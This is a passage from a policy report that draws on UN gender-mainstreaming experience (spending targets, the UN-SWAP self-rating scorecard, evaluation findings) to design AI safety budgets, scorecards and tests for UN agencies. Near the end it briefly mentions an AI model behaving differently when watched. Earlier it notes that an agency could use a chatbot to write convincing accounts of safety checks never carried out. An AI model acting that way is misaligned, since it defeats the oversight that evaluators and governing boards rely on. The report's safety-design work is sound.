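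If the projects were coded correctly, the target Canada missed did more good than the one it met. Some of the rise could be relabelling, since Oxfam found that many projects with the principal code did not deserve it. But it is harder for a manager to make gender equality the main purpose of a road project than to add a training course to it.

Targets also depend on governments continuing to pay. A 2021 French law set a target for 20 per cent of aid projects to have gender equality as their main objective by 2025. Focus 2030 reports that an average of 9 per cent of France's aid commitments had that objective in 2023–2024, and says that large aid cuts since 2024 have made the goal appear unattainable.

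### The Peacebuilding Fund's target

The UN Peacebuilding Fund offers the strongest case for a spending target. It pays for projects that prevent or help end conflicts. In 2015 it became the first UN fund for peace to spend at least 15 per cent of its money on gender equality, a goal the Secretary-General had set under resolution 1325. It then doubled the target to 30 per cent.

The UN Peacebuilding Fund counts money differently from the OECD. If a $2 million project devotes $600,000 to gender equality, the Fund counts $600,000. Under the OECD's rule, the entire $2 million would count if the project met the criteria. The Fund also uses its gender marker to decide what to pay for (UN Peacebuilding Fund, 2025). Since 2017 it has rejected projects that are not expected to contribute to gender equality and discouraged those that contribute only slightly. An applicant whose proposal would be rejected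 therefore has to change it to get funding.

The UN Peacebuilding Fund's *PBF Performance Framework* (2026) gives the results for each year. The last column multiplies the share by the total:

| Year | Total approvals | Target for gender equality | Share achieved | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $173.7 million | 30% | 40% | $69 million |
| 2021 | $195 million | 30% | 47% | $92 million |
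| 2022 | $231 million | 30% | 47% | $109 million |
| 2023 | $202 million | 30% | 47% | $95 million |
| 2024 | $116 million | 30% | 43% | $50 million |
| 2025 | $124 million | 30% | 38% | $47 million |

The Fund has beaten its target every year, and its way of counting makes the target much harder to beat by relabelling. But the figures come from its own review of project budgets, and staff have some freedom to decide which expenses count as gender equality. Spending on a peace committee that includes women, for example, might reasonably count in full, in part or not at all.

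But the amount fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025 while the Fund continued to beat its target, which protects a subject's share of the budget but not the size of the budget. The United Nations' *Peacebuilding Fund* (2026) reports that the Fund approved 48 initiatives in 28 countries in 2025. Projects focused mainly on women received 4.8 per cent of the money, down from 20 per cent in 2022. The Fund also missed a separate target of 25 per cent for projects focused on women or young people, reaching 19 per cent. An agency under financial pressure can keep gender equality in its ordinary projects while cutting the dedicated ones, which are the other half of the twin-track approach.

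A target for the share of money spent on safety would make even less sense for AI. A cheap test that stops a dangerous system is better than an expensive one that finds nothing, and an agency could raise its safety spending by choosing riskier systems. Drafters would do better to copy the Fund's rule that some projects get no money. They could also require agencies to record safety costs separately, so that a $20 million system with a one-page risk assessment is not counted as $20 million of safety spending.

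### Money for the UN's AI bodies

Resolution 79/325 limited support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to existing resources, so both began without a new budget for support staff. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies provide staff for the Panel's secretariat. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, coordinates it. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the same three organisations run the Dialogue's secretariat with the Secretary-General's office.

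In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (early 2026), a journalist asked how the UN could support the Panel when it expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", that member states were obliged to pay their dues, and that he expected them to change the UN's financial rules. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said it was a matter of obligation, not confidence.

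The Panel published its preliminary report on time and the Dialogue went ahead, so the shortage did not stop the first year's work. Its effects could be less visible. Borrowed staff still belong to organisations with their own work to do, and when those organisations cut posts, the Panel can lose help without any government voting to reduce its budget. UNESCO is a particular concern because it is about to lose the United States as a member, and the Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

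The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that shrinking donor contributions encourage UN entities to fight over AI mandates and lobby governments. UN Women faced similar competition from the agencies it was supposed to coordinate. If governments gave several agencies a safety mandate but only one pot of voluntary money to share, the agencies would probably produce more funding proposals than safety tests. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* doubts that bodies so dependent on American funding can be financially sustainable.

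Training and equipment for poorer countries would need a separate source of money. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* mentions a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. Donors can easily withdraw voluntary money, as happened to women's rights organisations in 2024. A government that votes for a safety mandate in return for help with testing would want that help to last longer than one donor's budget cycle.

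### A budget for 40 AI projects

A hypothetical agency has 40 AI projects, 10 of which could seriously harm people if they failed. It wants to check all 40 and pay outsiders to test those 10 each year. According to UN Women, entities counted gender teams, focal-point networks and training among the costs of their gender policies, so this budget includes the equivalent costs for AI safety and adds testing. The prices are round assumptions, which a real agency would need to replace with figures from its own salary scales and suppliers' quotes.

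The agency needs two staff, a P-5 and a P-4, to cover 390 days of work a year. The 40 routine checks take 120 days, at three days each. Preparing and following up the 10 outside tests takes 150 days, at 15 days per test, the time assumed earlier for an expert review. Meetings, incidents and advice to managers take another 120 days. Two people who each work 220 days a year can provide 440 days.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
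|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | One P-5 at $270,000 and one P-4 at $230,000, including pensions and allowances | $500,000 |
| Focal points | Eight people, 22 days each, at $800 a day | $140,800 |
| Training courses | Three groups of 20 staff, at $10,000 a group | $30,000 |
| Staff time on courses | 60 people, two days each, at $800 a day | $96,000 |
| Outside tests | Ten tests at $50,000 | $500,000 |
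| Repeat tests | Three systems fail and need a second test at half price | $75,000 |
| Total | | $1,341,800 |

The $50,000 for each test would pay for two specialists for 20 working days, at $1,250 a day each. In that time they could carry out the main checks on a food-aid tool, but not evaluate a frontier model from scratch. If the tool depended on a frontier model, they would have to rely on tests by the developer or a government institute.

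Testing is the least certain expense. At $20,000 a test, the total budget falls to about $1 million, and at $150,000 it rises to about $2.5 million. The agency should therefore get quotes for testing two or three real systems before it asks its governing board for money.

About $237,000 of the total is the cost of time from staff the agency already employs. If a finance officer left this out and said that focal points and trainees could do the work within existing resources, the focal points would have to give up 176 days of other work without anyone deciding what to drop.

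Whether an agency can afford $1.34 million depends on the size of its projects. That is about 3 per cent of the budget if the 40 projects average $1 million each, but 13 per cent if they average $250,000. An agency with many small projects should rely mainly on a shared team, or buy fewer systems. For the 729 AI projects that UN entities listed for 2024, the same cost per project would come to about $24 million a year, though sharing specialists would reduce that.

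The agency could pay for the unit from its core budget, so that the staff would not depend on a single donor. It could then charge each project for its test. The unit should choose and pay the testers, because a project manager would have a reason to pick a lenient one. With an average project cost of $1 million, a charge of about 1.4 per cent on all 40 projects would cover the tests.

Outside tests would also be the easiest item to cut, because no staff would lose their jobs. The agency's rules could bar the 10 riskiest systems from operating without a current test. A manager who wanted to save $50,000 by cutting a test would then have to give up the system as well.

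## Scoring agencies on their own reports

A rule against running untested systems works only if someone outside the project can find out which systems have a current test. The UN relies mostly on its agencies' own reports to track their work on gender. UN entities have rated themselves on UN-SWAP every year since 2012, so anyone designing an AI safety scorecard has more than a decade of self-assessment to learn from.

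### Indicators, ratings and evidence

UN Women has issued three versions of the scorecard. Entities used the first, with 15 indicators, from 2012 to 2017 and the second, with 17, from 2018 to 2024. They rated themselves on the third, with 18, for the first time in their reports for 2025.

UN Women's *UN-SWAP 3.0 Framework & Technical Guidance* (2024) sets out the current rules. For each indicator, an entity gives itself one of five ratings: exceeds requirements, meets requirements, approaches requirements, missing or not applicable. "Meets" is the minimum UN Women expects. The indicator on gender policy is typical of how the levels build on one another:

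- An entity approaches requirements if it has an up-to-date gender policy and a costed action plan.
- It meets them if it is also carrying out the plan on schedule and has spent adequate money on the policy.
- It exceeds them if it also reports on progress to its governing body regularly, at least every two years.

The weakest element sets the rating, so an entity that reports to its governing body every year but has fallen behind on its plan is rated only "approaches requirements."

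Entities must justify each rating in writing and upload supporting documents. They also submit an action plan for each indicator, with the next steps, a timetable, the people responsible and the likely cost. UN Women rejects reports whose plans contain no clear commitments, though stating a cost does not oblige the entity to spend the money. Some requirements still leave plenty of room for judgement. The guidance describes deciding whether a gender goal has adequate resources as "arguably a somewhat subjective process".

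Kamioka and Cronin (2019), in *Review of the United Nations System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality*, describe the yearly cycle under the first version:

1. The entity's focal point collects ratings from "business owners", the staff in charge of each subject. The head of audit, for example, might answer for the audit indicator.
2. Managers approve the draft, and the entity submits it online.
3. UN Women's help desk checks the ratings against the evidence and suggests changes, which the entity may ignore.
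4. The entity submits its final ratings, and UN Women combines them for the Secretary-General's report to the Economic and Social Council.
5. The head of UN Women writes to the head of each entity, comparing its results with those of similar entities and pointing out weaknesses.

The reports for 2025 were due on 22 January 2026, according to UN Women's *UN-SWAP 3.0 framework and technical guidance* (2025). Central offices supply common answers on audit, performance management and organisational culture, which departments of the UN Secretariat can adopt or revise. This saves work, but 40 of the 75 entities belong to the Secretariat, so one generous common answer could raise the ratings of up to 40 entities.

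### Results under the first two versions

Between 2012 and 2017, the share of ratings that met or exceeded requirements rose from 31 to 65 per cent. Under the second version, UN Women reports an increase from 57 per cent in 2018 to 80 per cent in 2024. The indicators changed in 2018, so the two series cannot be combined to show an improvement from 31 to 80 per cent. The number of entities also grew, from 55 in 2012 to 66 in 2017 and 75 in 2024.

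The second series has a further problem. UN Women says it left out "not applicable" ratings, but seems to have included them in the figure for 2018. UN Women's *From Reporting to Impact* (2025), a set of slides for the scorecard's annual meeting, gives the full breakdown:

| Rating | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Missing | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| Approaches | 43% | 25% | 15% |
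| Meets | 22% | 35% | 37% |
| Exceeds | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Meets or exceeds, leaving out "not applicable" | 34% | 64% | 80% |

In 2018, "meets" and "exceeds" together made up about 57 per cent of all ratings, but 64 per cent of applicable ratings. Starting from the comparable figure of 64 per cent, the increase to 2024 is 16 percentage points instead of 23, and the increase to 2019, when the share was 66 per cent, is about two points instead of nine.

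The improvement is still substantial. Most of it came from a rise in ratings that exceeded requirements, while the share that only met them hardly changed. Technical entities met or exceeded requirements in 63 per cent of their ratings in 2024, while every other type of entity scored above 80 per cent. This gap matters for AI because the agencies that write technical standards are among those a safety mandate would most need to reach.

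According to UN Women, 21 entities (38 per cent of those reporting) had an up-to-date gender policy in 2012, 54 (82 per cent) in 2018 and 65 (87 per cent) in 2024. Most of the increase had therefore happened by 2018. Under the second version, some administrative departments and training institutes could count a policy that dealt only with the balance of men and women on their own staff.

### A harder test in 2025

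UN Women's *Report on the implementation of General Assembly resolution 79/226* states that 69 per cent of ratings met or exceeded requirements in the first results under the third version, for 2025, compared with 82 per cent under the second version in 2024. Both figures apparently cover the 37 entities in the UN's development system, which would explain why the 2024 figure is not 80 per cent.

UN Women had deliberately made the scorecard harder. Its *Methodology for upgrading UN-SWAP 3.0 Performance Indicators* explains that the agency raised the requirements where a significant majority of entities already met them. Its *Comparison between UN-SWAP 3.0 and 2.0* (2025) shows how the requirements for strategic planning changed. Under 2.0, an entity could exceed requirements if its main plan included a goal that addressed the causes of gender inequality and it was on track to achieve that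 goal. Under 3.0, it also needs a gender analysis, suitable indicators, and adequate money and staff.

The UN's health agency, WHO, fell from 82 to 72 per cent and attributes the fall "strictly" to the higher standard. That may be right, but some entities were also losing capacity. UN Women's executive director told its board that 42 per cent of UN entities reported an actual or expected weakening of their arrangements for gender work in 2025–2026 (Bahous, 2026, *Our vision is clear, our movement strong, our resolve undeterred*). The totals alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. UN Women could have measured how much of the fall came from the new requirements by having a sample of entities rate the same year under both the old and new standards.

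Some agencies still did well. In *UNDP’s New Gender Equality Strategy*, Neto (2026) told the UN Development Programme's governing board that the agency had met or exceeded 83 per cent of the new requirements.

The results for single indicators are more informative than the total. Every development entity met or exceeded requirements on achieving its planned gender results, while only 19 per cent did so on financial targets and 29 per cent on training. These results are compatible because each entity chooses what to plan, so one with little money can plan something modest and achieve it. An indicator that every entity passes can't help a government decide which one needs attention.

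The result for gender policies is harder to explain. In 2024, only 17 entities in the whole system said they had a costed plan for their policy. A year later, 74 per cent of the development entities, or about 27, said they met or exceeded an indicator that requires them to be carrying out such a plan on schedule. Some may have written plans in the meantime, and others had misunderstood "costed" the first time. Only the uploaded documents would show how many plans were new.

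### The inspectors' review of 2019

The General Assembly asked the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight body, to evaluate the scorecard after its first phase. Kamioka and Cronin reviewed it between July 2018 and March 2019. They read the annual letters and internal evaluations, held 94 interviews, and sent questionnaires to 28 organisations that covered 55 of the 66 reporting entities. They also surveyed staff who worked on gender or the scorecard, 158 of whom replied, and held a focus group of about 45 people.

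They concluded that the scorecard had been an effective way to track progress and had spurred it in most entities. Almost every entity agreed that it had helped. Entities that started out weak on gender, including ITU, the UN's drugs and crime office and its intellectual property agency, said the scorecard gave them a benchmark and minimum standards. Agencies with an established focus on gender, such as UNICEF, said it complemented what they already did and helped them find remaining gaps. UNICEF also thought the indicators missed some of its progress.

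Much of this evidence is the opinion of people who find the scorecard useful in their own work. A focal point, for example, can show a reluctant manager a poor rating. The entities were also all under wider pressure to improve on gender, and the inspectors had no entities without a scorecard to compare them with. But Kamioka and Cronin also found specific changes, which are harder to discount. ITU appointed a senior gender affairs officer, who helped coordinate its reporting, and the drugs and crime office created a gender programme with its own team.

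The experience of the agencies that started out weak is encouraging for AI safety. Most UN agencies have no established practice for judging whether an AI system is safe, so their staff would learn something new from even a basic list of requirements. The gains might slow once every agency had written its policy and appointed its focal point.

The scorecard was also cheap to run. UN Women estimated that coordinating it took the equivalent of 2.5 positions and cost $322,454 in 2016–2017, not counting the time of staff in the reporting entities. The small budget limited how much the help desk could check. It had three weeks to review more than 900 ratings from 66 entities, excluding those on the evaluation indicator, which a network of UN evaluators reviewed. If the staff in all 2.5 positions had done nothing else for those 15 working days, they would have had about 20 minutes of staff time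 for each rating.

Kamioka and Cronin therefore put most of the responsibility for accuracy on the entities. They considered internal checks adequate in most entities, but warned that self-assessment has an "inherent bias". Fewer than half of the focal points who ran the scorecard inside their entities thought their own entity's checks were very effective. UN Women had planned for entities to review one another, but only three reviews, involving seven entities, took place in the first phase. The inspectors also doubted that peer reviews would be impartial enough. The scorecard's third version nevertheless requires a peer review every four years. It also gives credit for internal audits of gender policy, which may include a check of the ratings.

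The inspectors also objected to secrecy. UN Women had promised to keep each entity's ratings confidential, partly because it feared that publicity would tempt entities to inflate them. By 2019 Kamioka and Cronin thought this promise no longer served its purpose. Publishing only totals made it impossible to hold any one entity to account, so they recommended reporting each one's progress. UN Women now publishes each entity's results every year. It also introduced the requirement to upload documents in response to the same review.

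UN Women's original fear was reasonable, because agencies can also use a public score for publicity. The UN's computing centre, UNICC, announced several awards for its scorecard results (UNICC 2026). In 2024 it had met or exceeded requirements on 11 of the 14 indicators that applied to it, or 79 per cent. If all 17 indicators had applied, the same 11 would have given it 65 per cent. An organisation that mainly provides computing services may have good reasons to exclude three indicators, but the example shows how much an entity can raise its score by declaring requirements irrelevant.

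The inspectors did not examine whether the entities' programmes had achieved anything for women, or whether the indicators were the right ones. They wrote that it had "yet to be ascertained" whether an institution that met every indicator delivered better results. Their conclusion that the scorecard worked therefore applies only to how the entities organised themselves.

### What an average conceals

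Kamioka and Cronin also pointed out that the scorecard treats all indicators equally. In 2024, 36 per cent of entities met their financial benchmark, 43 per cent had equal numbers of women and men at all professional levels, and 63 per cent tracked their spending on gender equality. Suppose that the results for the other 14 indicators averaged 87 per cent. The unweighted mean is then:

(14 × 87 + 36 + 43 + 63) ÷ 17 = 1,360 ÷ 17 = 80 per cent

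This calculation is simpler than UN Women's method, which pools all the applicable ratings, but it gives the same total. A minister who saw only the 80 per cent figure would not learn that almost two-thirds of entities had missed their financial benchmark.

Giving the three weak indicators triple weight lowers the mean only to 71 per cent. An entity could still make up for poor funding with good results on, for example, communication, which are probably cheaper to achieve.

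A stricter rule would fail any entity that did not meet all three. At most 36 per cent of entities could then pass, because only that many met the financial benchmark. If the three results were unrelated, about 10 per cent would pass (0.36 × 0.43 × 0.63). The true figure would probably fall between the two, since an entity that meets a spending benchmark usually has to track its spending. The 80 per cent is the average share of requirements that entities met, while the 10 to 36 per cent is the estimated share of entities that met every critical one. Both are correct, but a governing board would get a very different impression from each.

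UN Women already applies the stricter rule within each indicator, where the weakest element sets the rating. It does not apply the rule across indicators, which is defensible for gender because an agency with a good policy and too few women in senior posts has still achieved something. But training all staff in AI safety does not get food to people if the agency cannot switch off a failing food-aid tool.

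The stricter rule also gives entities much more to gain from inflating a single critical rating. An entity that knows it will fail on one indicator has less reason to work on the others. Drafters could limit both problems by naming only two or three critical indicators, having someone from outside the project verify them, and publishing the remaining results separately.

### Reporting on AI in the UN and in companies

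ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 406 AI projects in the UN system in 2023 and 729 in 2024, an increase of 80 per cent. Some of that increase may come from agencies getting better at reporting their projects. The projects range from climate models to humanitarian tools, and the count does not measure how dangerous a failure would be.

According to the same report, participants at ITU's 2025 governance dialogue (a separate event from the 2026 Global Dialogue) proposed a UN-wide reporting framework on AI governance. They wanted the UN to establish it by 2026, modelled on existing climate accountability mechanisms, to track progress, spread good practice and hold institutions to global standards.

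This is a sensible proposal, but the last of those aims depends on standards specific enough to apply. UN-SWAP could build on the system-wide gender policy of 2006, but no equivalent standard covers the AI that agencies fund or recommend. Without one, agencies could report how many AI projects and training courses they had, and the framework would reward them for that activity.

Companies that develop advanced AI already report on themselves through the Hiroshima process, whose questionnaire the OECD launched in February 2025. The questionnaire covers seven areas, including how developers identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD names them but does not grade their answers.

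The OECD's approach has a clear advantage over the early UN-SWAP, because outsiders could read each company's answers from the start. An engineer can also learn more from a good description of a test than from the rating "meets". But without common grades, companies that describe their testing at different lengths and in different terms are hard to compare. A company with poor safeguards can also describe them well or decline to take part. By 2017, 94 per cent of UN entities were reporting under UN-SWAP, so few could avoid a poor score by staying away.

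A safety scorecard for international bodies could combine fixed requirements with published answers and documents. Some test results would have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how testers broke into a system might help an attacker. An agency could still publish the date and type of each test and whether the system passed.

### Five indicators for a safety scorecard

The five indicators below are a hypothetical starting point for agencies that use, fund or recommend AI systems. The evidence is what an agency would need to claim that it met requirements.

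| Indicator | Evidence required | How an agency could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: the agency lists all its AI systems and rates the risk of each | The list, matched against contracts and grants | Buy an AI tool as "analytics software", or rate a dangerous system as low-risk |
| Testing: people outside the project have tested the current version of every high-risk system | Full test reports, including the version, the languages and the failures | Choose an easy test, or test an old version |
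| Fallback: staff can keep services running safely without the system | Records of unannounced drills | Warn staff in advance, or hold the drill on a quiet day |
| Incidents: the agency reports serious failures within a fixed time | The incident log, compared with complaints and appeals | Define "serious" so narrowly that nothing qualifies |
| Response: managers fix each serious problem, stop the system or accept the risk in writing | Dated decisions with the responsible manager's name | Reclassify serious problems as minor, or sign every acceptance without reading it |

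The inventory needs the closest check because the other four indicators do not cover systems that are missing from it. If an agency has tested seven of its ten high-risk systems, its testing rate is 70 per cent. Reclassifying the other three as low-risk would raise the rate to 100 per cent without any new tests. The agency's finance office could help prevent this by sending the shared review team a list of all software contracts, including those that project managers do not describe as AI. Someone outside the agency should also have to approve any claim that an indicator does not apply.

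The incident indicator could penalize honest agencies if it counted failures, because an agency that invites and investigates complaints will record more of them than one that does neither. The rating should therefore depend on how quickly and fully an agency reports incidents, and a large agency that reports none for several years should be asked why.

For all five, the best evidence is the records staff create as they work, such as contracts, test logs and appeals. Text that an agency writes for the scorecard is weaker evidence and is becoming easier to produce. UN Women now offers entities a chatbot, trained on its guidance, as a "reporting assistant and thought partner". This may help an overworked focal point understand the rules, but an agency could use a similar tool to write a convincing account of safety checks that nobody carried out.

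An annual report would also be too slow for some purposes. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete grows roughly tenfold in a year. A supplier may replace the model inside a tool several times between two reports. Yearly scores work for inventories and drills, but the agency should have to repeat a test whenever the supplier significantly changes the system.

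Testing and fallback should be the critical indicators, because an agency that fails either one cannot show that it can detect and reverse a dangerous failure. An agency that met the other four indicators but had not tested its food-aid tool would score 80 per cent on an unweighted scale. The report would serve the agency's governing board better if it gave no total, named the untested tool and stated the date the agency would switch it off.

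## Telling real change from box-ticking

Even a board that knows which tool is untested must rely on the agency's own account of everything else. Outside evaluators have checked agencies' claims about gender since the 1990s. They wanted to know what mainstreaming had changed for women, but they mostly wrote about procedures because agencies had recorded little else.

### What outside evaluators found

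*Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), written for the African Development Bank, compared evaluations of donor agencies. Risby and Todd collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that covered gender across a whole organisation or theme. They left out reviews by agencies' own managers. They coded the reports for four things they thought mainstreaming needed: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives for staff to use them.

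Risby and Todd concluded that mainstreaming had not made gender everyone's business and that results were scattered. They had planned to document the results in more detail, but most donors had no system for recording them. The synthesis is therefore good evidence that donors failed to do what they had promised, but much weaker evidence about how women would have fared if they had done it. For example, many of the evaluations recommended stronger accountability, but Risby and Todd warned that discussion of its effects was "almost entirely hypothetical", because no donor seemed to have a coherent accountability system to evaluate.

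UN Women faced the same difficulty with its *Review of Corporate Gender Equality Evaluations in the United Nations System* (2015). Its reviewers found 62 documents and kept 17 evaluations completed between 2006 and 2014. Thirteen covered individual agencies, three covered peacekeeping missions and one covered 26 parts of the UN Secretariat. The reviewers judged the work against the scorecard's top ratings, but almost all of it predated the scorecard, so the review mainly provides a baseline. It also includes no technical agencies, the kind that would write AI standards.

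Seven of the evaluations reported on results, but they mostly covered what agencies had done and produced, with little on what had changed for women. Only the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) systematically measured outcomes as well. None of the gender policies that evaluators had assessed set out how its activities were supposed to lead to equality. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) evaluated the Secretariat in 2010. It found the link between the Secretariat's procedures and their results "weak or missing", and could not say whether mainstreaming had advanced equality.

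OIOS returned to the subject in its *Synthesis Review on Advancing Gender Equality in the United Nations Secretariat* (2023), which summarises what Secretariat entities had done to mainstream gender and contribute to equality, in order to share ideas that could help senior leaders and programme managers. OIOS lists no important or critical recommendations from the review, so no department had to accept or reject one, or report back on what it had done.

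An agency with poor records may also be doing more for equality than it appears to, but somebody has to visit to find out. Evaluators who did field research for some of the 17 evaluations found contributions that the agencies' own monitoring had missed. Outside checks are still less common than self-rating. In 2023, 60 per cent of UN entities rated themselves even on the scorecard's indicator for evaluation, according to UNEG, the UN's network of evaluators.

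### Where gender work made a difference

The clearest results in UN Women's review come from peacekeeping. Evaluations of missions in East Timor, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of Congo found that small gender units helped women stand for election, influenced constitutions and helped police deal with family violence. The units worked closely with local women's movements and had expert support from headquarters. Some gains faded after missions closed and other parts of the UN took over.

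The specialists in these units worked directly on gender, so their success supports the dedicated half of the twin-track approach at least as much as it supports mainstreaming. Evaluators also had no similar missions without gender units for comparison. Still, they could name particular laws, candidates and police services that the units had influenced, and most agencies could not offer evidence this specific.

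UNICEF's regional office for East Asia appointed ordinary staff as gender focal points, one for each subject it worked on, and put the deputy regional director in charge of them. Whenever a country office was preparing its action plan, the regional office sent a team made up of a gender specialist and someone from each subject. Evaluators concluded that this helped bring gender into every sector while the plan could still change. At the French development agency, evaluators also found focal points effective, though many left quickly and managers had not given them a formal mission (AFD, 2022).

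For AI safety, UNICEF's timing is probably the easiest part to copy, since a reviewer can change little once an agency has signed a contract.

### How a commitment evaporates

Evaluators use the term "policy evaporation" when a commitment is lost between the policy document and the work on the ground. For example, a donor's promise that its irrigation projects will serve women farmers as well as men can disappear without anybody opposing it.

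A policy may disappear before any project begins. Norway adopted a gender strategy for its aid in 1997 and followed it with an action plan. Nobody revised the plan, which "died a quiet death", and evaluators later couldn't find it in the aid agency's archive.

If the strategy is carried out, a project officer has to find out who farms the land and who controls the water. Canada's policy required this kind of analysis, but evaluators found that 23 per cent of its projects had no analysis and another 67 per cent had an inadequate one, so only about one project in ten met the policy. In the Netherlands, staff had to put projects through a screening test that included the policy on women, and many treated the test as "an administrative ritual" on the way to approval.

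The irrigation engineers also need someone to advise them. The Asian Development Bank's policy called for four gender specialists, but the bank had two between 2005 and 2008 and trained fewer staff than planned. Britain's aid department folded its gender training into other courses, hoping to connect it with technical skills, but the training more or less stopped. In the UN, many gender focal points were junior or already had full workloads that managers did not reduce.

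The people supervising contractors as they dig canals may never have seen the gender analysis. Evaluators thought the British department's gender manual was excellent, but the staff they interviewed didn't know it. Officers in many agencies included gender to get a project approved, then concentrated on what they saw as its real purpose. Emergencies make this worse. Some UNICEF staff regarded gender as a luxury when their job was to save lives.

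If nobody has budgeted for monitoring, the final evaluation will cover how much land the canals water but not who uses it. The designers of the next project then see no benefit from the promise to women and have less reason to repeat it. Risby and Todd call this a vicious cycle and put much of the blame on senior managers who announced a policy and moved on to other priorities. Their synthesis quotes the view that "When you have 50 priorities, you have none", and a safety mandate would add another priority to the list.

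Auditors have counted some of these losses in the European Union, whose treaties oblige it to promote equality between women and men in all its activities. *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (European Court of Auditors, 2021) assesses whether the European Commission promoted equality in the budget from 2014 to early 2021. The auditors read the Commission's strategies and budget documents and examined five funds that made up 66 per cent of the 2014–2020 budget. They reviewed 12 programmes in Spain and Romania and hired an expert to study farm payments in four countries.

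| Stage | What the auditors looked for | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing proposals | Impact assessments from 2017 and 2018 that mentioned gender equality | 6 of 129 |
| Setting objectives | Spending programmes with an explicit gender equality objective | 4 of 58 |
| Choosing indicators | Performance indicators related to gender equality | 29 of more than 1,000 |
| Estimating spending | Programmes that estimated their financial contribution to gender equality | 10 of 58 |

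Some low figures are defensible, since a programme to dismantle old nuclear reactors may not need a gender objective. The first row is harder to defend, because an official can't know that a proposal has no effect on women without checking. The Commission couldn't blame a lack of data either. The EU's statistical office breaks down about two-thirds of its 2,786 social policy datasets by sex, but the auditors found little sign that the Commission had used them systematically.

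They did find that gender equality got into programmes more easily where the law set detailed requirements. The rules for the EU's regional and social funds, for example, required governments to consider it when preparing, running, monitoring and evaluating programmes. The Commission's first proposal for the next budget period left out an equivalent provision, but a later version restored something similar.

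The Council of the European Union responded to the audit in 2021 with conclusions in which it "notes" the recommendations. In November 2022 the auditors reported on all the EU's cross-cutting priorities. According to The Brussels Times' *The Commission needs to improve budget reporting on cross-cutting policy priorities*, they examined 11 programmes that accounted for 90 per cent of payments up to the end of 2021 under four budget headings. EUobserver's *Gender equality least-included goal in EU budget, auditors find* reports that gender equality was the least well covered priority. The payments examined only run to the end of the year of the first audit, so they can't show whether its recommendations eventually worked.

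### The argument over counting

Feminist scholars have objected that agencies count women, or budget lines for women, and stop asking why women are worse off. *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute's Gender Centre, takes an example from the scholar Jacqui True. A project in Bangladesh lent mobile phones to poor women to connect them to the market but left the causes of their poverty untouched, which an evaluator could miss even with an accurate count of the phones.

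The commentary, published on 28 August, applies the objection to the first Global Dialogue. On the main stage, gender came up mostly in statistics about sexual deepfakes, while a side event on gender and AI drew people who were already convinced. The commentator warns that AI safety could suffer in the same way if officials judge it by "countable deliverables while the conditions that produce the harm go unexamined". For example, an agency might report how many staff it had trained in AI safety without ever asking why it keeps buying systems that nobody can inspect.

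Most of the commentary's remedies concern meetings, such as showing participants' feedback during a session and bringing people with different views into the same room. An agency could not use these to find out whether its food-aid tool was safe. The commentator also wants evaluations of AI capability and safety that are independent of developers, so the commentary does not oppose all measurement. It gives no example of counting that has already damaged AI safety work.

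The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared independent evaluations from 2024 and 2025 of gender work at four development banks. All four now score projects on gender at the design stage. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of operations with some gender element rose from 49 to 99 per cent at the Asian Development Bank and from 44 to 93 per cent at the World Bank.

Gender mainstreaming grew mostly by reaching more projects. At the World Bank, a growing share of these projects scored low. Staff on low-scoring projects might count female beneficiaries or consult women without addressing any inequality. Staff at the Asian Development Bank added meaningless gender indicators to get loans approved. At IFAD, the time and money available for designing projects fell as compliance with gender mainstreaming rose. Managers had begun to treat a score for a project's design as a measure of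 its results.

Defenders of counting can reply that people easily ignore a goal nobody measures. Risby and Todd's vicious cycle starts with missing data, and UN evaluators found good work in the field that nobody could use to defend a budget while it went unrecorded. The EU had spending targets for some other priorities but not for gender equality, which then came last. This comparison is only suggestive, because governments may have set targets for the priorities they already cared about most.

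The critics are most persuasive about numbers that an agency can improve without fixing the problem. But a number can also lead an evaluator to look for a cause that the agency might otherwise miss. In the earlier food-aid example, the tool wrongly refused households headed by women four times as often as other households. Perhaps it relies on mobile-phone records, and many of these women borrow a phone. The agency could add a few points to every woman's score, which would narrow the gap but leave the bad data in place. It would do better to stop using phone records for people who share phones.

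### Measuring disasters that have not happened

Wrongful refusals are common enough to count, but the worst harms are too rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a safety mandate works. If an agency has a 2 per cent chance of an AI disaster each year and a mandate halves it to 1 per cent, the agency's chance of avoiding disaster over ten years rises from 82 per cent (0.98 to the power of 10) to 90 per cent. The agency would probably avoid disaster over that period with or without the mandate.

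Pooling data across agencies helps. Among 75 such agencies, about 14 would suffer at least one disaster in ten years without the mandate and about seven with it. Evaluators might then detect the difference, but only after people had been hurt in several places. They would also need the risks to stay constant for a decade, which is very unlikely with AI.

An agency could instead measure how well its staff find and fix dangerous faults. An outside team might hide 20 faults, such as a missing district or a mistranslated question, in a test copy of the food-aid tool, then record how many the staff find and how quickly they restore correct lists. If the staff find eight in the first year and 17 in the third, and the hidden faults are similarly difficult each year, they have become better at finding faults that could harm recipients.

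The outside team can plant only the faults it has thought of. Staff who become good at finding missing districts may be no better at noticing that a model behaves differently when somebody is watching. The agency should therefore also count the projects it changed or stopped because of a safety finding, and have someone check whether the changes removed the danger.

### Incident reports, model tests and independent review

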